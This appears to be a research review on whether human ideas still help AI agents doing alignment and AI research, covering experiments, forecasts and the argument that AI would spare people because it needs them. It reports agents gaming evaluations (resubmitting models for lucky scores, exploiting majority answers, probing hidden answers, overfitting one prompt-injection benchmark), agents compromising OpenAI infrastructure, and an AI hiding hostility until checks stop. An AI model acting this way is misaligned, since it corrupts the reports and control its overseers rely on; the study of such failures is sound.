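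The best methods also improved scores on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did well on most audits by Petri, a tool that generates new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. But the methods may have made the models somewhat less capable. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general skills, but their check could miss a drop of about ten points, and instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods.

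A later search found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. No method that the study reports as its best came from cheating.

### How the human ideas compared

For the comparison with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. Each researcher had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and help with writing, but the concept had to be their own. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

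The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent of the gap, while the agents' best method closed an average of 85 percent over several runs. But the best human idea did much better than the others, and the agents' best method beat it by only 20 percent.

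The contest was uneven because the researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The highest of 150 scores is also likely to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as support for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison between people and AI. Under that division, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

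### Starting the agents from human ideas

In the more useful experiment, Chen and colleagues launched 30 new runs that each began with one human idea, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before improving it. They could bring in other ideas at any time, and could drop the human one if something else clearly worked better after a fair trial.

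After the same number of attempts, the two groups had similar scores. Unlike most of the earlier experiments, this one directly tests complementarity, because it compares AI given human ideas with AI alone and allows both the same number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also paid their researchers $150 an hour for the human ideas, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chip for training, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960. For the price of one such idea, a lab could pay for the agents' time in an extra run. If the human ideas didn't raise the score, they were a net loss.

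Giving the agents a wider range of human ideas didn't help either. Chen and colleagues tested three kinds of team on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each. One had no human idea, one had a single idea shared by all five agents, and one had a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The teams with five different ideas began with more varied methods. On a scale where 1 means eight families of methods are equally common, they scored about 0.63 at the start, compared with 0.50 for teams with a shared idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team scored near 0.13, which means nearly all their attempts belonged to one family.

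### Why the human ideas may not have helped

One likely reason is that the agents would have found similar ideas anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the honest answer it would have given without pressure. For example, the model should name the correct capital of Australia even when offered a tip to name the wrong one.

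Tests were also quick enough that an agent starting from a poor idea could try dozens of others within two days, so the starting point soon stopped mattering.

The agents' usual search missed some good methods. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. The winning method for power seeking did much better in the Petri audits than the one from the ordinary run, but the winning method for sycophancy did worse. An unusual idea could therefore still help, but here changing the rules was enough to get one from the agents. The judges rated both winners as more novel than the human ideas for the same failures.

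### How far the result reaches

The experiment tests whether a new idea from a researcher adds anything to what the agents can find in the literature. Chen and colleagues caution that it doesn't test whether human ideas help in general, because both groups of agents read the same published research. Older human ideas may have been important. When the team removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though this compares only one run of each kind.

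The agents also received ordinary human ideas rather than the best ones. Most of the ideas for deception did badly when the team tested them alone. A lab that asked 30 people for ideas would probably run quick tests first and develop only the strongest ideas. The experiment doesn't show how much that would help. The strongest researchers may not have taken part, and people with more time and a personal stake in the problem might have had better ideas.

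The study had only about four runs of each kind per failure, so it could have missed a small benefit. The instruction to implement the human idea first may also have hidden such a benefit, because early attempts went to that idea even when it was bad.

People also supplied the questions. Chen and colleagues chose the failures, the models and the benchmarks, and the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. A team of agents that worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and widened it on the other. The agents had found a way to do well on one test without fixing the underlying behaviour.

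The study includes an early attempt on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Trained on that data, Opus 4.8 closed 65 percent of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues did not test whether human ideas would have closed the rest.

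### The weak-to-strong study

An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), suggests that a small amount of human direction can help. It concerns how people would train an AI that is smarter than they are and whose work they can't reliably judge. The study used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter AI.

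The main task was to decide which of two chat replies was better. The small model, or teacher, labelled examples and made many mistakes. The larger model, or student, had to learn from those labels and still become better than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

> performance gap recovered = (student's score with the teacher's labels − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

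Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels. If the student reaches 75 percent with the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had far more chances to improve, because they ran for a combined 800 hours and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

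Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents without directions and another in which each agent had a different direction. Anthropic describes these directions as slightly different and intentionally ambiguous. The team with directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. The agents without directions soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers.

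This seems to conflict with the jailbreak experiment, where different starting ideas made no lasting difference. Chance may explain part of the conflict, since Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. The later agents also used a newer model and began with a shared survey of the literature, so they may have needed less help.

The kind of help also differed. A vague direction leaves an agent free to work out the details, while Chen and colleagues gave their agents a complete method to implement. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the agents wasted time on them. Detailed proposals, whether written by humans or AI, may therefore be a poor way to help agents that can run their own tests.

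A list of vague directions takes little time to write, so it could be worth writing even if it helped only slightly. But it isn't clear that a person has to write it. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether this kind of research needs "taste or just diversity".

### Designing the evaluation

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Their agents showed why by exploiting evaluations in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On a mathematics task, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could score well without solving the intended problem. They also extracted hidden answers by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

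The results also didn't carry over reliably. One of the agents' two best-documented methods worked on new datasets in both mathematics and coding, but the other failed on coding. When the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could be noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

An evaluation rests on the hypothesis that a model with a good score will also behave well in real use. Human hypotheses could therefore remain valuable for designing evaluations after agents no longer need people to suggest methods. Neither study tested whether people are better than AI at designing evaluations. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new, or looked too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Somebody has to suspect that such a failure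 exists before agents can start working on it.

### Judging safety proposals without a score

Much alignment research has no benchmark to improve, so researchers have to choose projects by judgment. TASTE (Baig et al.) tested this judgment on 92 pairs of safety proposals. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while other researchers agreed with them 77 percent of the time.

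Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals in answer to questions based mostly on real human projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points, so the 77 percent figure describes the clearer cases.

Most other models did no better than guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are strong at many other tasks. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is small. But its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it could think for longer.

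Some of the gap between models and people may be easy to close. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. They think future models could close the gap.

TASTE measures selection, so it doesn't show whether people have better ideas of their own. Baig and colleagues separately compared human and AI proposals, and each won about half the time. But the reviewers agreed with each other only about half the time, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about quality.

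In an informal trial in December 2025, two AI-written proposals competed in a real selection round for a research fellowship. The judges were not told that AI had written them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. People had picked these two from 40, so a typical AI-written proposal would probably have done worse.

### Why people may matter longer here

Without a clear score, AI loses two of its main advantages. Companies can't easily train a model to do something if they can't tell when it has succeeded, and agents can't try 150 methods and keep the best. Carlsmith distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science based on experiments or mathematics, and conceptual research, which relies mainly on thinking and argument. He expects AI to take over conceptual alignment research last, because its results are the hardest to evaluate.

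A model may pass every honesty test while it is too weak to do much harm. Researchers can't safely test whether a much more capable successor would also be honest by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so the question is partly conceptual. Bowkis and colleagues call such problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

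That last part weakens the case for relying on people. If human judgment is systematically flawed, an AI that learns from it will pick up the flaws, but people who do the work themselves will make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether" despite a lack of evidence. Experiments eventually corrected them. In alignment, the correction might come only after a company has released a dangerous system.

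In the discussions recorded in TASTE, 23 percent of disagreements came mainly from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. Another 21 percent came from weighing importance, practicality and novelty differently. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good, so it isn't obvious whose judgment an AI should match.

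Human ideas could still be useful if people and AI make different mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated studies to have more errors in common than human studies do, because the agents share the same training. Suppose a model is dangerous and five AI-designed tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss the danger once in 100,000 cases. If they all depend on the same assumption, they may all miss it in 10 percent of cases. A human test that misses the danger 30 percent of the time is less reliable than any of the five, but if it fails independently of them, adding it would reduce the chance that every test misses the danger from 10 to 3 percent.

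This benefit depends on the human test being independent, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that human researchers share biases too. People who take most of their ideas from AI would probably share its errors.

### Can AI learn the harder work?

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first and using the results to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For example, researchers could train an AI on easy problems and check its work on slightly harder ones. If it did well, they would have some reason to trust it on problems too hard for them to check. He warns that an AI secretly working against its developers could behave well until the checks stopped.

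Bowkis and colleagues are more doubtful, even about AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Breaking a hard question into easier parts may not help either, because someone still has to judge how much the answers depend on the same assumptions.

Human work may also be useful as training material. Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from and few experts to give feedback. A researcher's idea might therefore improve future models even if it didn't help the agents that started from it.

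Models are getting better at judging arguments about questions that nobody can settle by experiment. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of this skill with tests of consistency and decision theory. The best model, Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on judging arguments around August 2027. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score mainly shows that a model agrees with her. Opus 5 also did no better than chance on TASTE, so skill at judging arguments evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about which research to do.

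## Forecasts of how long human ideas will matter

Hardly anyone has forecast when human ideas will stop improving AI's research. Checking such a forecast would require experiments like the one in alignment research, where agents worked with and without human ideas, repeated in each field as models improved. Forecasters usually predict benchmark scores and company announcements instead, because those are much easier to check.

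### What forecasters predict instead

One popular proxy is the time horizon measured by the evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. This trend mostly measures execution, because someone has already chosen each task and decided what counts as success.

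The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. Its science questions include what share of new-drug sales will come from drugs that AI discovered, and how likely AI is to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's work with Claude would count under the second question whether the decisive idea came from him or from the model, so even a perfect forecast would reveal little about whether AI needed his ideas.

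In an early 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defines three milestones for AI in an industry. AI reaches "adequacy" when the industry would still produce some output if all the people left, "parity" when losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

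Supremacy is the closest milestone to the point when human ideas stop helping, but the two could happen at different times. Human ideas might become worthless earlier, while people still did other useful work. Or they might still help after supremacy, if removing everybody would raise output but keeping a few of the best researchers would raise it more.

Cotra's median date for parity in AI research is early 2030, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE stands for software engineering). Adding a year to get early 2031 for supremacy probably gives too early a median, because each step has some chance of taking very long and those chances build up over successive steps. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood post, expects about 1.75 years between parity in AI research and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything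 if parity comes before 2035, but his median dates for the two are about 3.5 years apart.

### Extending the TasteVal trend

The simplest calculation starts from the compute multiplier of 2.3 that Opus 5.5, the best model on *TasteVal*, achieved against the experts. Suppose a model stops benefiting from human suggestions when its multiplier reaches 10. That threshold is arbitrary, but it makes the arithmetic easy:

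> doublings needed = log₂(10 ÷ 2.3) = 2.12

The time this takes depends on which doubling time holds:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 |
|---|---|
| 1.7 months (fast end of the 95% interval) | 4 months |
| 3.0 months (trend since December 2025) | 6 months |
| 5.0 months (slow end of the interval) | 11 months |
| 14.0 months (trend before December 2025) | 30 months |

Counting from autumn 2026, the recent trend reaches a multiplier of 10 in spring 2027, and the older trend reaches it in spring 2029. The starting point is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and across that range the recent trend would take between 4 and 9 months to reach 10.

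Other trends from the same benchmark are slower. If final results keep doubling every 14.6 months, they will improve by only about a third in the six months it takes the compute multiplier to reach 10. Models are also getting better at predicting how an experiment will turn out, but Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models won't close 90 percent of the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction until October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. A person's hunch about which experiment will work may keep some value until then.

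Human ideas could still help even if the multiplier were 10, because it compares AI alone with a person alone. A model could match the expert's 40-hour result in four hours when a human idea would have let it finish in three.

The value of such an idea depends heavily on what the experiments cost. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so a suggestion that saved a tenth of that would be worth $28, much less than the $119 cost of an hour of an expert's time. On a project that spent $1 million on computing, saving a tenth would be worth $100,000. Human suggestions could therefore stop being worth their cost on small experiments long before they do on the largest ones.

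The recent trend may not last. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if combining and adjusting known methods stops being enough. But they also suspect that companies haven't yet trained models specifically for experimental taste, and that doing so could speed up progress.

### How the AI Futures Model uses research taste

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses assumptions about research taste to forecast dates. It simulates a leading AI company in three stages: AI takes over all the coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without people. In the model, human researchers are obsolete from the end of the second stage.

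Taste matters so much in this model because a company with unlimited coders soon runs short of computing time for experiments. It can then progress faster by choosing better experiments:

> research effort = research taste × rate of running experiments

As software improves, AI's taste gets better, but the next improvement gets harder to find. Suppose that each time software efficiency doubles, taste rises by a factor of 2^*m*, while the effort needed to keep progress at the same rate rises by a factor of 2^*β*. If *m* is larger than *β*, taste improves faster than the difficulty grows, and progress keeps accelerating.

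In a taste-only singularity, once AI has taken over all AI research, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research takes less time than the one before because research taste improves, without extra computing or better coding. In the model's median case in December 2025, each doubling took 20 percent longer than the last, so if the first took 10 months, the next two would take 12 and 14.4. If each doubling instead took 30 percent less time, the next two would take 7 and 4.9 months, and any number of doublings would fit into about 33 months, though real progress would reach some limit first.

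Doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations that used the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters on the project. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo chose more aggressive settings. Jaffe and Sherburn took Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 and replaced his assumption about taste with the TasteVal trend:

| | Kokotajlo's settings | With the TasteVal trend |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in general capability per doubling of taste | about 8 points | 4.6 points |
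| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when, at virtually all intellectual tasks, its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. The median date moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

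Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They assume that the trend continues, that it holds for experiments far larger than one chip can run, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments. The 4.6-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 3.1 to 8.8. The slow end of that interval is slower than Kokotajlo's original assumption, so the TasteVal data are compatible with no change to his forecast.

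### Weaknesses of the model

The model's main weakness on the question of human ideas is its assumption that a researcher with worse taste than the AI contributes nothing, even if some of their ideas would never have occurred to the AI. In the model, AIs replace whichever researchers they outperform, and the company's taste is the average of whoever remains. If human and AI ideas complement each other, people will remain useful for longer than the model predicts. Their taste may also improve, since AI coders let them run more experiments and learn from more results.

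The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of its model's settings rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model's forecast of when AI will automate research more than its forecast of how fast AI will improve afterward. With his settings, the automation of coding comes five years later, in 2034, if METR's time horizon is assumed to grow at a constant exponential rate instead of an accelerating one. Lifland moved his own median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data.

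The forecasts have also changed a lot. Corrections to an earlier version pushed the forecast for full automation of coding back by three to five years. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a mid-2026 revision, AI Futures Project lowered its probability of very fast progress by including the time it takes to train each new model. It also clarified that its dates assume companies go as fast as the technology allows, so a law or a voluntary pause would delay the milestones.

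*TasteVal* also applies its trend to an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In this model, AI could keep improving its own algorithms under most of the economists' assumptions, but only if no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to people, improvement sustains itself under only the more optimistic half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. Rapid progress in the model depends on labs no longer needing human researchers, so the model can't be used to predict when that will happen.

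### Company targets

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, reports that the company has met the first target by its own measurements. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

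Such an intern doesn't need ideas of its own, so meeting the target is evidence about how well AI can carry out research. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. That could be because agents plan badly or researchers prefer to do the planning themselves.

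More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't separate new ideas from corrections and clearer instructions, so this is only weak evidence that the agents needed human ideas.

The 2028 target is more ambitious, though OpenAI still describes an AI researcher working under human supervision. The company may also choose to go more slowly. In the summer, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the whole industry will slow down.

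Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt puts the chance of this at around 6 percent. He uses his own definition because he found Anthropic's too vague to check. Anthropic has met one easier target by its own measure, which is little record for judging the harder ones.

### An outside forecast of AI research

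In spring 2026, Greenblatt gave a 26 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, removing every person from AI research would slow it by only about 5 percent. Before that year's models were released, he had thought this about half as likely. His median forecast for parity, a weaker milestone, is early 2031.

His reasons concern ideas and judgment more than coding. When he set agents to improve some AI software that was already well optimised, they struggled mostly with finding good ideas and choosing well among them. He thought it would take "at least several years" for AI to match top experts at getting the most from expensive experiments. The later TasteVal results came from cheap experiments, so they don't contradict this, but they make a long delay less likely.

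Greenblatt also describes a stage before full automation in which people supply ideas and some of the taste while AI works alone for months. He expected large gains from having a person give agents tips for 15 minutes every so often, perhaps once a day, although the agents weren't very good at using advice. These are one researcher's impressions of models from early 2026, but they directly address how human ideas and AI work complement each other, which most forecasts don't.

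### Expert surveys

One problem with using surveys to estimate dates is that small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for machines being able to do every occupation. Another problem is that neither question covers whether human ideas would still help.

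Recent expert forecasts have also been too cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best model to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That score was based on only 15 problems, so one lucky solution would have added almost 7 points. But the institute had already found similar underestimates on three other benchmarks.

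Experts who were too pessimistic about AI coding could still be right about research ideas. Programming problems are easy to train on because they come with automatic tests, but there is no such test for whether a research question is good.

### The chess precedent

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but people could still improve on a computer's play for years afterwards. A "freestyle" tournament in 2005 let people and computers enter in any combination. Kasparov recalls in a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, beating grandmasters who also used computers.

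By 2026, human-computer chess teams had lost their advantage over computers alone. Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that computers alone would now crush these teams in a contest to win the most games per dollar. A team can still draw by playing every move the computer suggests, but then the person only adds to the cost. People still helped eight years after Deep Blue's victory, but stopped helping at some point in the next 21 years.

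If AI research had the same minimum delay as chess, human ideas would remain useful until at least 2034, eight years after Opus 5.5 overtook the TasteVal experts. Cotra forecasts a much shorter gap of about a year between parity and supremacy, because AI systems doing research would speed up the development of their successors, which the chess programs of 2005 could not do.

People could stay useful for longer in research than in chess, because a scientist may know about a failed experiment that nobody published, whereas both chess players can see the whole board. The amateurs of 2005 won because they were skilled at directing their computers' analysis, not because they had better chess ideas. In research, the corresponding skill would be choosing which of AI's hypotheses to test. Chess is good evidence that people don't immediately become useless when machines surpass them, but it is a poor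 guide to how long they stay useful.

### Needing ideas and needing labour

AI could stop needing people's ideas long before it stops needing their labour. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) sets the milestone as a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people, which would require them to run their own mines, power stations and chip factories. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates when this will happen with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance within 20 years below 10 percent, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

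Lee expects the physical world to cause most of the delay. Six years earlier, he had watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Humanoid robots also have nothing like the human hand, and a robot that needs repairs every few days isn't worth buying. Even with a prototype as capable as a person, Lee would allow 10 to 20 years to build the hundred million or more robots that might be needed.

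Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, so better AI would make existing designs far more useful. AI might also find an approach that doesn't need humanoid robots, such as tiny machines based on biology. She would look for steady improvement in robot hands and steady growth in robot production. Lee would watch the cost of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair.

They disagree much less about thinking. Lee can imagine an AI making all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots could replace human workers. People with cameras and earpieces would carry out its instructions. His 50-year forecast is therefore about labour, not ideas.

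One of Lee's arguments does apply to both. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of what the workers know is unwritten. A technician's guess about why a machine keeps failing is a hypothesis, and it may depend on years of watching that machine. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

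### Forecasts by field and stage

Published forecasts cover AI research and physical production much better than other fields. The inferences below are based on the experiments in each field, and allow more time where tests are slow, where AI lacks unpublished information, or where experts can't agree on what counts as success. The dates are rough guesses that assume no law or agreement slows AI down.

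| Field and stage | When people stop adding much, or the nearest milestone | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI research: choosing cheap experiments on a fixed problem | 2027, or 2029 at the older rate | Inference from *TasteVal*, using the arbitrary threshold of 10 |
| AI research: choosing expensive experiments | At least several years after spring 2026 | Published judgment by Greenblatt |
| AI research as a whole: parity | Early 2030 (Cotra) or early 2031 (Greenblatt) | Published medians |
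| AI research as a whole: supremacy | Within about a year of parity | Published forecast by Cotra |
| Alignment: new methods for failures with a benchmark | No measurable gain from human ideas in 2026 | Result of one experiment |
| Alignment: designing evaluations and conceptual work | Early to mid-2030s | Inference; Carlsmith expects conceptual work to come last |
| Mathematics: ideas for solving stated problems | Already little for many problems; 2027 to 2029 for most | Inference from the 2026 results |
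| Mathematics: posing questions and inventing concepts | Around 2028 to 2033 | Inference, with little direct evidence |
| Biology: proposing more hypotheses | Already little where a laboratory has a long backlog of good ones | Inference |
| Biology: choosing hypotheses and interpreting experiments | 2030s, sooner if laboratories share unpublished results with AI | Inference |
| Political science: choosing questions | No date, since graders disagree about which questions are valuable | Inference |
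| Producing chips, power and machinery: parity | Mid-2032 (Cotra) | Published median, reported by Redwood Research |
| All human labour: self-sufficient AI | By about 2036 (Cotra) or 2076 (Lee) | Published forecasts in Cotra and Lee |

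## The argument that AI would keep people alive because it needs them

AI may need human labour for decades and human ideas for at least a few more years. Some people take comfort from this, because it seems to give even an AI that cares nothing for people a reason to keep them alive. Their argument has two premises:

1. A powerful AI will do whatever best serves its goals.
2. Its goals require something that people supply and that it can't get any other way.

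If both are true, killing everyone would be a mistake by the AI's own standards. Scientific ideas are one candidate for the "something".

Both sides of the debate tend to accept the first premise. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for making advanced AI safe, explains that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal. Writers usually cite this as a reason to fear an indifferent AI, which might take resources people need to survive.

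The second premise is a much stronger claim than complementarity. In Anthropic's alignment experiment, the alternative to using human ideas was a few agents working without them. But a powerful AI would compare using human ideas with everything else it could do with the same resources, such as building new kinds of AI.

The AI also has to know that it needs people. Hong found that current models prefer their own output to better human work, and an AI with that bias could kill people whose ideas it needed.

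### From steam engines to scientists

The novelist Samuel Butler made a version of the argument in "Darwin Among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). He imagined that machines were evolving and would one day rule the world, with people as their domestic animals. The machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people to fuel, repair and reproduce them.

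Butler thought this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and he saw that people had every incentive to help them do it. He ended the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately. In his later novel *Erewhon*, he compared people to the insects that many plants need to reproduce.

Sotala's draft of the survey had a category called "They Will Need Us" with almost nothing in it, so in 2012 he asked readers of an online forum for more examples. The category doesn't appear in the published version, but the discussion turned up several forms of the argument.

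The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge reportedly told an interviewer that people could serve as a backup, because they would eventually build advanced AI again if all the machines failed. An AI that kept people for this reason would have to keep a lot of them, since rebuilding an industrial economy takes millions of workers with many different skills. But the AI they built the second time might not share the goals of the first, in which case the first would gain little from keeping people as a backup.

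Another suggestion was that an AI would study people to learn how intelligent life develops, which could help it predict what aliens are like. But it might learn most of this from records or from watching a single generation.

A third idea is that machines can't be truly creative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains a related claim that the philosopher J. R. Lucas made in 1961. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that the rules can neither prove nor refute. Lucas argued from this that the human mind is not a computer, but philosophers have raised many objections. Even if Lucas was right, an AI might have no use for the abilities that only people have. Claude also found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT with no human input,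 despite any such limit.

The version of this argument closest to scientific ideas is about an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives two examples. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that an AI with a preference for simple explanations would love people because they are good at finding them. The AI company xAI has said it will make its AI care about truth and curiosity, on the theory that such an AI would want to keep people around.

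### How the argument differs from gains from trade

Economists have a separate reason to think AI might leave people alone. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, so people wouldn't have to supply anything irreplaceable.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 hypotheses or check 100 results, while a person can write one hypothesis or check ten results. For each result it checks, the AI forgoes writing one hypothesis, while the person forgoes only a tenth of one. If the AI gives the person one hypothesis for every two results the person checks, both gain.

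An hour of the person's checking is worth at most ten hypotheses to the AI, because it could do the ten checks itself by producing ten fewer hypotheses. If the food, land and energy that support the person for that hour could instead run enough AI to produce 20 hypotheses, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Sotala and Yampolskiy similarly object that the trade argument assumes an AI lacks either the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and trade with somebody more productive.

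The economist Gregory Clark uses working horses as an example. Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines had taken over much of their work. There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed.

The economist Robin Hanson's proposal depends less on people being useful. He hopes AIs will find it in their interest to uphold a legal system that protects everyone's property. People could then live on their wealth, as retired workers do, even if they had nothing left to sell.

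### Which people an AI would need

An AI that needed human ideas might not need many people. The writers in the Stanford experiment averaged 5.5 hours per research idea. Someone working at that rate for 1,600 hours a year would produce about 290 ideas, so about 3,400 people could supply a million a year.

That figure is too low if the AI wants good ideas. Exceptional researchers come from a large population with schools and universities, and Semmelweis got his decisive clue by working in a hospital. An AI that depended on such clues would need hospitals, laboratories and the people who keep them running. Even so, most of the world's eight billion people contribute little to research, even indirectly, and the argument gives an AI no reason to keep them alive.

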